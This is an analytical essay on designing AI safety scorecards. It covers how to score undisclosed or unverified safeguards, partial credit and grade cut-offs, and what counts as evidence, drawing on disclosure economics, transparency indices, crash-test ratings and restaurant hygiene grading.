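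An evaluator can also make disclosure easier. If the burden of disclosing in the example fell from 10 to 5, correct inference alone would lower the cut-off to 10. The scorecard would get as many disclosures as it did with the penalty, and the silent firms would score 5, their true average. A short form or a confidential auditor might achieve this, whereas a harsher rule would only produce more unfair zeros.

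Suppose an evaluator would score a crisis detector at 1 if its developer provided proof of it and at 0.6 if the developer said nothing. If the proof costs the company as much as half a point is worth to it, the developer will stay silent, because proof would add only 0.4 points. If silence scored zero, proof would add a full point, and the developer would provide it.

The burden of disclosing is measured here in points, so it depends on how much the developer cares about its score. A company that sells to schools may think a point on a child-safety scorecard is worth weeks of work, while a company whose customers have never heard of the scorecard may think the whole rating isn't worth an afternoon of paperwork.

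### When the developer may not know

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business. An earnings forecast, for example, can move a company's share price without changing what the company will earn. He argued that investors can't be sure a manager has the information, so they can't tell a manager who is withholding bad news from one who has no news.

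Suppose disclosure is free again, but 20 of the 100 firms have never measured their quality. Their true average is 50. The other 80 know theirs, and the worst of them can stay silent and be mistaken for firms that don't know. If readers infer correctly, the cut-off for disclosing settles at about 31. Around 25 firms know their quality is below that and stay silent, as do the 20 that don't know theirs. Together, these 45 firms average about 31.

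Scoring silence as zero would make the 25 firms disclose, because each would rather have its true score than a zero. Only the 20 firms that had never measured their quality would stay silent, and they would get zero even though their quality averages 50. The penalty may still be worthwhile if it gets those firms to start measuring.

AI developers sometimes lack the information they are asked for, as Chub AI and Nomi did when Australia's regulator asked for their error rates. But a developer nearly always knows whether it has an age check, even if it doesn't know how often children get past it. Not knowing is therefore a better excuse for silence about how well a safeguard works than about whether it exists.

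### Readers who trust silence too much

Grossman and Milgrom's argument also depends on readers assuming the worst when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. In theory, senders should have disclosed nearly everything.

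Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers should have treated silence as a bad sign, but many were not sceptical enough. Jin and colleagues also asked players what they believed. Senders withheld more when they expected receivers to be more lenient, and their expectations were accurate on average. Receivers also acted in line with their beliefs, so their mistake was to overestimate how favourable the withheld information was.

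Receivers trusted silent senders too much when they did not get repeated feedback. In the game, feedback can show a receiver what a silent sender was hiding. Parents reading a chatbot scorecard seldom learn whether an app had crisis detection if its developer said nothing about it. A company that buys AI agents every year and inspects them afterwards might learn faster.

Suppose disclosure is free, half of readers assume that a silent firm is average, and the other half correctly infer the average quality of silent firms. The trusting half rate a silent firm 50 and the others rate it about 17, for an average of 33. Firms that would score below 33 if they disclosed, a third of the total, therefore stay silent, and the trusting readers overrate them by 33 points on average.

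When a scorecard gives a low score to a developer that doesn't disclose a safeguard, readers who trust the score don't have to work out what the silence means, and the developer no longer benefits from staying silent. With a neutral "unconfirmed" label, readers have to work that out themselves. The experiment is a reason for evaluators who use this label to also report how often unconfirmed safeguards turn out to exist.

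The senders' accurate expectations also suggest that an evaluator should announce its rule before collecting evidence, because a developer that learns about a penalty only when the scorecard comes out can't respond to it in time.

Two players in an experiment have much less at stake than an AI company and its customers. A scorecard that has for several years given no credit for silence can help show whether real developers respond to a penalty.

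### Three years of the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Each of its 100 indicators covers a piece of information, such as the size of the training data or the company's whistleblower policy, and a company gets a point for each one it discloses well enough. The index measures transparency, so a zero for undisclosed information is accurate. Its record can show whether penalizing silence leads companies to disclose more, but not how the penalty affects the accuracy of safety scores.

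| Edition | Companies scored | Who prepared the reports | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the index team for the other six | 41 | 95 |

The penalty accounts for part of the jump in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in 2024. Every company the index had also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models.

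But the method had also changed. In 2023 the researchers looked for information that companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators, and counted anything new in it. Wan and colleagues credit this change with much of the improvement. New disclosures earned three companies about half of their points. Some of these took very little effort, such as stating that the company had used no human labour to create training data. The low score gave companies a reason to disclose and the form made it easy, so the 2024 results don't show how much each contributed.

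Showing companies a draft seems to help too. In 2025, the researchers sent each company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by an average of 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Most of the changes were responses to what companies sent, but a few came from the researchers applying their criteria more consistently.

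The best example is the protection of model weights. The White House commitments study found no disclosures on this from 11 of 16 companies, whereas eight of 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute the better result to new disclosures that the index prompted. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different companies and used different criteria. Still, Anthropic and Google both received credit for disclosing such measures, although they had cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

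### Why the average fell in 2025

The mean score dropped by 17 points in 2025, and Stanford CRFM presented this as companies scoring worse. The set of companies scored, the indicators and the companies' behaviour all changed at once. We can use the published scores to separate the effect of the change in companies from the effects of the other two.

| Group | 2023 mean | 2024 mean | 2025 mean |
|---|---|---|---|
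| All companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 | – | about 55 | 49.2 |
| Six companies scored in all three years | 35.8 | about 53 | 43.0 |
| Four companies new in 2025 | – | – | 21.5 |

(Wan and colleagues print two different 2025 scores for Anthropic and Meta. The table uses 46 and 31, the ones that fit their overall mean.)

Changes in who took part explain most of the fall. About three of the 17 points came from the departure of companies that had scored above average in 2024. More than eight came from the arrival of DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company. The remaining six or so came from the nine companies present in both years.

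Those six points reflect both a harder test and greater secrecy. The researchers kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55. They deliberately made some indicators harder to meet. A company could previously earn a point by partly describing what its model could do, but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to get. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and could sometimes earn a point by explaining that another company held the information.

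The average also combines large rises and falls. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which builds models for businesses, by 16. The other seven fell by about 14 points on average, with Meta down 29 and Mistral down 37.

Some of these scores fell because the companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs had reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but no longer named one. Meta had reported the type of chip and that it used 16,000 of them. For its newer model, it reported the type of chip and the total hours of use, but not the number of chips. Mistral lost the point for open weights because its flagship model was no longer open, which is more a change of business strategy than a decision to disclose less.

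The penalty looks more effective over a longer period. The six companies that the index has scored every year averaged seven points more in 2025 than in 2023, on a test that was stricter in several places. But that gain came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which improved by 41 and 27 points. Meta and OpenAI scored highest of the six in 2023 and lowest in 2025. Both became less open even though the penalty was in force for all three years.

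### What companies keep back

Companies disclose most where it costs them least, as Verrecchia's model predicts. In 2025 they earned an average of 69% of the points both for information about how they release their models and for acceptable-use policies, which they have to write for customers anyway. They averaged only 26% for computing power and 15% for the properties of their training data.

Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to keep quiet about their data. Google argued that precise figures on computing power could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 indicators with the same sentence, which called the information proprietary. An evaluator can't easily tell how much of this secrecy protects something valuable and how much is habit.

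IBM's results make the larger claims about cost harder to believe. The company earned all 34 points for data, computing power and other resources used to build its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that the differences largely reflect company choices. They also suggest that IBM has more to gain from disclosure, because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know what went into it. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. IBM may therefore face much the same costs as its competitors but benefit more from disclosure.

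A poor score may have little effect on companies with other priorities, such as the largest developers. The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the 2025 index (Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta) scored between 31 and 46, well behind the leaders but ahead of the worst performers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

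That is a hypothesis, and similar legal and commercial pressures could produce similar scores even if no one watched the ranking. If the hypothesis is right, a penalty for silence would push a company near the bottom to disclose the items that are easiest to disclose, but only until it reached the middle, where one more point would no longer affect its reputation. The harder items would stay hidden, and for a safety scorecard these could include the ones that matter most.

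### Companies that decline to take part

A developer can also ignore the evaluator. According to Stanford CRFM, 74% of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% (seven of 23) did in 2025. Of those that declined, one said it was not an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business-focused company, and a third said its team was too busy.

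The researchers scored six of the 16 companies anyway, using public information. The other ten, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, got no score. A penalty for silence can't influence a company that can leave the scorecard by not answering, so an evaluator who adopts this penalty needs to rate important developers whether or not they cooperate.

The six companies that submitted no report averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that did. The lack of a report doesn't account for the whole 29-point gap, because those six companies were somewhat less open to begin with. Wan and colleagues looked separately at six indicators on which a company's own report could make little difference, such as whether it had released its model's weights. Companies that submitted reports averaged 4.6 of those six points, and the others averaged 3.5.

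The Future of Life Institute rates companies whether or not they answer its survey. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it sent nine developers 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Five answered, and xAI missed the survey for the first time since the index began.

| Company | Answered in Summer 2026 | Grade in Winter 2025 | Grade in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
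| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | No | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | D | F |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | F |

The five developers that answered the survey averaged 1.83, and the four that did not averaged 0.58. But the reviewers had many other complaints about those four. They criticised xAI for "gaping holes" in its tests for dangerous capabilities and over reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. Z.ai answered the survey and still dropped a grade, finishing 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

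The direct penalty for not answering was probably small. Taking part in the survey is one of ten indicators in one of the index's six domains. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they had weighted those ten equally, raising that indicator from an F to an A would have added about 0.07 to a company's overall score. That would have barely lifted xAI from an F to a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral would still have failed.

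Answering the survey could help a company more by giving reviewers something to credit in the other domains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, but the institute says that Meta and Google DeepMind either gave details of theirs in the survey or had published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Meta and Google DeepMind got a D+ and a C- for governance and accountability, while the four companies that ignored the survey got three Fs and a D-.

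## How pass, partial and fail grades shape what developers build

A developer can raise its score by disclosing a safeguard it already has or by building a new one. If it builds one, the grading scale affects which version it chooses. For example, a chatbot company can ask users for their date of birth at almost no cost, while verifying their identity costs money and deters some of them. If a scorecard gives both age checks the same mark, most companies will ask for a date of birth.

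On a yes-or-no scale, like the one in the White House commitments study, scorers have only one line to draw for each item. But a developer gets no credit for a safeguard that falls just short, or for improving one that already passes. A three-step scale adds a middle mark, usually worth half a point. Finer scales reward smaller improvements but give scorers more boundaries to disagree about.

### What "partial" has meant

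In October 2023, just before an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published 42 best practices for leading AI companies. Six companies released their safety policies on the same day. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared those policies with the government's list. The team of 15 gave a company 2 points for each practice it met, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it failed, then turned the total out of 84 into a letter grade.

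"Maybe" means that the scorer is unsure, but it was also the only mark available for a practice that a company had half adopted. Google DeepMind lost points because it was still preparing its policy on managing risks as models become more capable. Anthropic lost points because it seemed to have misread a question about training data as one about user data, so it may only have needed to clarify its answer.

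The review concluded that no company met more than 82% of the practices. That figure is Anthropic's score, 69 of 84 points. Anthropic could have earned it by meeting 34 practices and maybe meeting one more, or by meeting 27 and maybe meeting the other 15, in which case it would clearly have met only 64%. Readers would have to open the team's spreadsheet to find out which. A company that maybe met all 42 practices would score 50%, the same as one that met 21 and failed the rest.

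Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, used a finer scale in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' policies for limiting catastrophic risks on 65 criteria, using seven unevenly spaced marks.

| Mark | What the policy contains | What it suggests about implementation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No mention | No sign that the company has considered it |
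| 10% | A minimal reference | Awareness, but almost no detail |
| 25% | Limited information | The company has started thinking about it |
| 50% | Decent information | Partly in place, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail | Thorough, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail | Complete and mature |
| 100% | Exceptional depth | Exemplary |

The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because Stelling and colleagues thought that telling a bare mention from no mention took more precision than separating two middling policies. They admit that the line between 25% and 50% is not always sharp. The scale also relies on detail and implementation going together, but a company could describe a procedure at length before starting on it, or run a good one and write little about it. The researchers scored only whether a policy describes a process, not how good the process is.

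A policy can rank high on this scale with thin coverage. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each got 25% on the criterion of having an executive in charge of risk, for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. A policy that earned 25% on every criterion would have come third of the 12, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) and just ahead of G42, whose policy SaferAI had helped to write. The low marks at the bottom of the scale limit this effect. A policy that barely acknowledged every criterion would get 10%, enough to beat only Cohere. If a bare mention had earned half credit, the same policy would have scored 50% and ranked first.

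Wording also affects scores. Meta finished a point ahead of Google DeepMind, partly because Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company could therefore raise its score by changing "may" to "will". A firm promise is useful because outsiders can hold the company to it, but it doesn't make a product safer by itself.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes grades from A to F on each of seven criteria, such as credibility and external scrutiny. Each grade depends on how well the policy satisfies the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement and whether the effort matches the stakes. This comes closer to measuring quality, although according to the paper, graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart. A developer aiming for a C would at least have to improve its policy, whereas it could have got a middle mark on the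 2023 review's scale by being vague.

### Ten cheap safeguards or two good ones

Suppose a developer has a budget of 10 and a scorecard lists ten safeguards. A full version of each costs 5. A partial version costs 1 but gives only 10% of the protection. The developer can afford ten partial safeguards, two full ones, or one full and five partial.

| | Ten partial | One full, five partial | Two full |
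|---|---|---|---|
| Protection, in full safeguards | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Score if a partial earns 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Score if a partial earns 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Score if a partial earns 0.1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Score if a partial earns 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose two full safeguards protect users twice as well as ten partial ones. If a scorecard gives one point for a full safeguard and half a point for a partial one, the two full ones score 2 and the ten partial ones score 5. A developer that builds the ten partial ones isn't cheating, because it has spent its whole budget on safety and built what the scorecard rewards.

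A partial safeguard costs a fifth as much as a full one, so partial credit favours partial safeguards only when it is above 0.2. At 0.1, the score matches the protection. An evaluator who can't measure protection that precisely can still get the incentive right, since any credit below 0.2 leads this developer to build two full safeguards.

Giving partial safeguards no credit also works in this example, but it fails when they are useful. Suppose each one still cost 1 but gave 60% of the protection of a full safeguard. Ten of them would then be worth six full safeguards, but a yes-or-no scale would push the developer to build two full ones instead. It would also give a start-up with a budget of 4 no reason to build anything, because the start-up can't afford a full safeguard.

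The credit for a partial safeguard should depend on how well it works. A self-harm filter that works on half of a chatbot's conversations might deserve half a point. A date-of-birth question that any child can answer falsely deserves very little. Evaluators who give every partial safeguard the same credit will give some too much and others too little, and developers will tend to build the ones that get too much.

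The definition of "partial" matters as much as the points it earns, because the scorecard gives a developer no reason to do more than the minimum that qualifies. If any self-harm filter earns half a point, a company gains no points by extending its filter from 10% of conversations to 60%. An evaluator could require at least 50% coverage for the half point, or add another grade to the scale.

### Half a point for a claim nobody has checked

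Giving half credit to an unverified claim creates a different problem, because making a false claim takes even less work than building a partial safeguard. Some evaluators may still want to give half credit because they consider an unverified claim better than silence but worse than proof.

Suppose a developer doesn't have a crisis detector. If it admits this, it gets zero. If it claims to have one, it gets half a point unless the evaluator catches the lie. Let *q* be the probability of getting caught, and suppose a developer caught lying loses 2 points instead. The expected gain from lying is 0.5(1 − *q*) − 2*q*, which is positive whenever *q* is below 0.2. A developer that cared only about its score would lie unless it expected the evaluator to catch at least one false claim in five.

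The less often the evaluator catches lies, the larger the penalty has to be.

| Chance of catching a false claim | Penalty needed to make lying unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than 0.5 points |
| 20% | More than 2 points |
| 10% | More than 4.5 points |
| 5% | More than 9.5 points |

On a ten-item checklist, a 9.5-point penalty would erase almost any product's score, so an evaluator would have to be very sure that the claim was false when the developer made it, and not just out of date. It is easier to cut the credit for unverified claims. If such a claim earned 0.1 points, a 2-point penalty would be enough to deter lying as long as the evaluator caught about one false claim in 20. If it earned nothing, developers would have nothing to gain by lying.

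Half credit can also change a ranking. Suppose product A scores 70%, including half credit for four unconfirmed safeguards that its developer claims to have. Product B scores 60% and is missing four safeguards. If B's developer hides that they are missing and claims to have them, B rises to 80% and overtakes A, even though its developer has built nothing new.

Evaluators can make false claims riskier by withdrawing credit for all of a developer's unverified claims if they expose one as false. Each extra lie then puts credit for the others at risk. If evaluators check each of developer B's four false claims with a 20% chance of exposing it, and the checks are independent, they have a 59% chance of exposing at least one.

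A broken promise is harder to penalise, because the company may have meant it at the time. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although its policy had committed it to sharing results. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety policy, but what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. Scorecard publishers who can't fine anyone can at least record the broken promise and stop giving credit for similar ones.

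### Separate marks for completeness and evidence

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by giving each safeguard two marks, one for how complete it is and one for how good the evidence is. The table shows three crisis detectors that could all get half a point on a three-step scale.

| Crisis detector | Completeness | Evidence | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers half of the product's models, and the evaluator has confirmed it | Partial | Confirmed | Extend it |
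| Covers every model, according to the developer | Full | Claimed | Prove it |
| Covers half of the models, according to the developer | Partial | Claimed | Extend it and prove it |

The self-harm check that Nomi described to Australia's regulator is a real example of the third case. Finer scales don't remove the problem. On Adversa AI's 0-to-3 scale, an agent's approval requirement can get 1 point because the user can switch it off in one step, or because the evaluator could only infer it from the agent's design.

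If the scorecard needs a single number, the evaluator can multiply the two marks. Suppose a detector that covers half the models gives half the protection, and the evaluator gives an unverified claim a 0.6 chance of being true. The three detectors would then score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Under the count-as-absent rule, they would score 0.5, 0 and 0. In both cases, the reader can see how the evaluator calculated the scores.

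### Cars strengthened on the tested side

American crash tests show how closely companies build to a rating. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side of a car hits a barrier. Manufacturers responded quickly. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 of them changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

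IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings at 40 miles per hour on the passenger side. Only one would have been rated good. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open.

Two of the vehicles, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue, had visibly different structures on each side. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still held up less well on the passenger's side. IIHS thought the manufacturers had probably used stronger or thicker material on the driver's side only, a difference an inspector couldn't see. An AI evaluator who reads a description of a safeguard could miss a weakness in the same way.

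Seven vehicles is a small sample, and cars are never perfectly symmetrical, because the steering wheel and pedals need extra bracing. But both models IIHS tried in an older test, in which the car hits the barrier with more of its front, did well on the passenger's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test on the opposite side, so manufacturers that sell worldwide have a reason to strengthen both sides, but only IIHS ran the newer test.

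The manufacturers had reason to start with the driver's side. Every car has a driver, and IIHS had encouraged companies to improve that side first if it meant improving more vehicles sooner. The rating made drivers safer but did less for front-seat passengers, more than 1,600 of whom died in frontal crashes in 2014.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and ten midsize cars earned a good rating in the first round, according to *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test*. From 2024 it combined the driver's and passenger's sides into one rating, according to *About our tests*. But the back seat had also fallen behind the front. *Small cars falter in updated moderate overlap crash test* reports that in newer vehicles, passengers wearing seat belts now face a higher risk of fatal injury in the back than in the front. This is because manufacturers had put better airbags and seat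 belts in the front and rarely in the back, not because the back seat had become more dangerous.

An AI developer could respond to a scorecard in the same way. If evaluators always test crisis detection with typed messages in English, a company has little reason to make it work in Spanish or in voice mode. Testing every language and mode would be expensive, but evaluators can pick some at random. IIHS does this when it tests roof strength, according to Kelsey Mays, writing for Cars.com. It chooses the driver's or passenger's side at random, so a manufacturer has to reinforce both.

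Random checks work against false claims too. An evaluator who can check only one claim in five still has a 20% chance of exposing any given false claim, provided the check is conclusive and the developer doesn't know which claims will be checked. If a check exposes only half of the false claims it covers, the evaluator has to check two in five to have the same chance.

### Required safeguards

In the budget example, a scorecard could cap a companion chatbot's grade at a D unless it has full crisis detection and a full age check. A developer with ten partial safeguards would then get no more than a D, whatever its total, while one that spent its budget on the two required safeguards could do better. The cap would also keep a high average from hiding a serious gap. A chatbot with nine minor safeguards and no crisis detection shouldn't get 90% and an A.

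*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* raises the same concern, pointing out that a policy with an F for credibility and robustness would not be praiseworthy even if it had an A for everything else. As one remedy, it suggests multiplying the scores for its three categories: effectiveness, adherence and assurance. A policy that scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would then get 0.08, while one that scored 0.63 on all three would get 0.25, although both average 0.63.

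The rubric's suggested formula also multiplies each category by a weight, but the weights wouldn't make any category count for more. Doubling the weight on effectiveness doubles every company's total and leaves the ranking unchanged. To give effectiveness more influence, the evaluator would have to raise its score to a power, for instance by squaring it.

A cap on the grade is easier to explain than a product of scores. A parent can understand "no crisis detection, so no grade above D", and the developer knows what to fix. IIHS has used requirements this way. When it published the SUV results, it was considering making good passenger-side protection a condition of one of its safety awards.

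Evaluators should keep the list of required items short. If a scorecard requires all ten safeguards, it becomes a single pass-or-fail test, and a developer that can't meet one requirement can't improve its grade by working on the other nine. Making an item a requirement also makes the judgement on that item far more important than the rest, and this pressure may affect how graders score it.

### Scores that stop at the cut-off

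Restaurants in Los Angeles County get a hygiene score out of 100 but display only a letter, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Makofske (2017), in *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption*, analysed 140,163 inspections from October 2014 to September 2016 and found that the most common score was 90, the lowest score that earns an A.

Restaurants might have been doing just enough to get an A. To test this, Makofske looked at 11 violations for which an inspector could deduct either 2 or 4 points, depending on severity. If a restaurant has already lost 8 points, a 2-point deduction leaves it with 90 and an A, while a 4-point deduction leaves it with 88 and a B. He compared such cases with inspections of slightly cleaner restaurants whose grade would be the same with either deduction.

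Inspectors gave the smaller deduction to the cleaner restaurants about 57% of the time and to those with a grade at stake about 74% of the time, although the latter had more violations. The gap was larger, at about 40%, when he compared inspections of the same restaurant. He estimated that inspectors had improved the letter grade in up to 5,921 inspections, about a quarter of those in which the choice of deduction could affect the grade.

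The evidence points to inspectors more than restaurants. The pattern held for all 11 violations, including poor handwashing, which staff could easily avoid while an inspector was watching. Five zip codes also had 10.9% of the suspicious inspections but only 3.7% of all inspections, as would be expected if a small group of inspectors were responsible.

New York has a similar pattern. Lower scores are better there, and 13 is the highest score that earns an A. About three times as many restaurants scored 13 as 14, according to barfblog's *Are NYC health inspectors inflating restaurant grades?* (2014). Restaurants can also contest violations at a hearing. Rothbart's paper on resolving disputes in NYC's restaurant grading initiative covers 222,527 inspection records and finds that officials were more likely to reduce violations when a grade was at stake, especially near a cut-off.

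A 2013 rule change in Las Vegas made it possible to estimate how many violations restaurant inspectors had left out. Until then, a restaurant lost one point for each minor violation. Afterwards it lost none, although inspectors still had to record them. Makofske (2022), in *Disclosure Policy Design and Regulatory Agent Behavior*, estimated that under the old rule, inspectors had under-reported minor violations by 38% to 39% when a restaurant was close to losing its A, and by 90% when a single minor violation would have dropped it below an A.

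Los Angeles later tried something close to a cap. From 2017, a restaurant with more than one severe violation lost an extra 3 points. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, found that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction when the new rule put a letter grade at stake. The county had meant to get tougher on severe violations, but some inspectors responded by recording fewer violations as severe. Replacing those inspectors might not help, because they seemed stricter than their colleagues in general and more lenient only when a grade depended on it.

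In the 2023 review, Meta scored 48% and got an F. Changing three fails to "maybe" would have added three points out of 84, enough for an E. Nothing suggests that any scorer was tempted to do this, but a company selling a product would have good reason to argue over those three items.

Publishing the number beside the letter would help, as Makofske suggests, because readers could see how close an 89 is to a 90. One person could also judge the items while another adds up the total, so that the first doesn't know when a grade is at stake. For a required safeguard, the evaluator can set a measurable standard in advance, such as the share of test messages that a crisis detector must catch.

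Who pays the grader also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, found that the auditors reported 7% of plants exceeding the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. In a two-year field experiment, Duflo and colleagues changed the auditors' incentives to reward accurate reporting. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

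Letter grades may also have done less for public health than people thought. One study credited the Los Angeles grades with a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning, and cities around the world cited it when they adopted grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result didn't hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades arrived, and illness then fell even in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their systems. The paper did not re-examine the original study's finding that inspection scores had improved.

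### When coarse grades do better than fine ones

All this may be a reason for an evaluator to publish exact scores instead of letter grades, though economists have found two situations in which coarse grades work better.

Coarse grades can motivate more effort than exact scores when the people or companies being graded care mainly about their rank. Suppose one developer would score 85 without much effort and 95 if it tried, while a weaker rival would score 60 or 70. With exact scores, the stronger developer wins either way and has no reason to try. If the evaluator gives an A for 90 or more and a B for everything else, the stronger developer has to make the effort or tie with its rival. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) showed that when students care about their rank and differ in ability, the best fixed grading scale is always coarse. That scale also gives fewer As than there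 are top students, so they have a reason to work for one.

They also found that fixed standards motivate students better than grading on a curve, as long as students' scores are independent. Safety scorecards have another reason to avoid a curve. If the best two of nine developers always got an A, a company could earn one because its competitors had become less careful.

This argument is weaker for AI companies that care about something other than rank. A business customer may want to know exactly which safeguards an agent has, and a developer that sells to such customers gains from each one it adds. The grades in the example also give the weaker developer no reason to improve, because it gets a B whether it tries or not. A lower cut-off at 65 would give it a grade to aim for.

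The second situation is when an evaluator needs developers to cooperate. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) considers a certifier who wants to inform the public as accurately as possible but can grade only firms that apply. Applying has a cost, so a mediocre firm won't apply if its grade would reveal that it is mediocre. It may apply if it can get a plain "pass" that puts it in the same group as better firms.

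In the earlier example, 100 firms have quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that taking part costs each firm the equivalent of 40 points, and that readers correctly infer the average quality of each group. The certifier can publish exact scores, grade pass-fail, or use what Harbaugh and Rasmusen call an honours scheme, which gives most successful firms a plain pass and publishes exact scores only for the best.

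| Scheme | Firms that take part | Typical error in readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20 | 21 points |
| Pass-fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Top 50 | 14 points |
| Honours: pass from 40, exact scores from 80 | Top 60 | 10 points |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across all 100 firms.)

With exact scores, a firm at 60 would have to put in 40 points' worth of effort to prove its score. Readers would otherwise put it at 40, the average for firms that stay out, so it would gain only 20 points. Under the honours scheme, readers know that a firm with a pass is between 40 and 80, so they put it at 60. Firms without a pass average 20. A pass is therefore worth 40 points, just enough to match the effort, and 40 more firms take part than with exact scores.

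If taking part costs 10 points, the top 80 firms take part under exact scores, and the typical error is under 3 points, compared with 14 under pass-fail. In this example, pass-fail beats exact scores only when the cost is above about 31 points. An honours scheme beats both here whatever the cost, but this doesn't hold for every spread of quality. When most firms are of poor quality and taking part is expensive, plain pass-fail can be best.

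Harbaugh and Rasmusen stress that this reason for coarse grades applies only when a rater needs permission. A camera company can't stop reviewers from testing its cameras, so review sites can give precise scores. Product labels fit the pattern. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels in developed countries, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did.

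An AI scorecard often includes some items that outsiders can test and others that they can't. Anyone with an account can test parental controls, so giving them a coarse grade would discard information for no benefit. To assess the security around a model, an evaluator needs documents that only the developer has. A company with middling security might share them in confidence if the published result would only be "meets the standard", but refuse if it would be a score of 55.

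Harbaugh and Rasmusen treat each firm's quality as fixed, so their model covers what readers learn from grades but not how grades affect what developers build. A company that barely passes has no reason to improve unless it can reach the next grade. Honours grading keeps some incentive to improve, because a developer near the top can still earn an exact score and raise it. To give companies in the middle a reason to improve, an evaluator could raise the pass mark every year or two and announce the new standard early enough for them to meet it.

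## What should count as proof that a safeguard exists and works

An evaluator might mark a crisis detector "confirmed" based on a sentence on the developer's website, a technical document, a statement to a regulator, a batch of test conversations or a look at the code. A developer without a detector could easily produce some of these but not others. They also differ in how much they show about whether the detector works.

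### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Bare claim | That the developer is willing to make it | Anyone can make one for free |
| Specific documentation | What the developer designed, and for whom | The product may not match the document |
| Statement with legal penalties for falsehood | That the developer will risk a fine over it | The developer may be honestly mistaken |
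| Outside behavioural test | How the product responded that day | The test may miss the cases that matter |
| Inspection with internal access | What is running and how staff use it | The developer may steer what the inspector sees |

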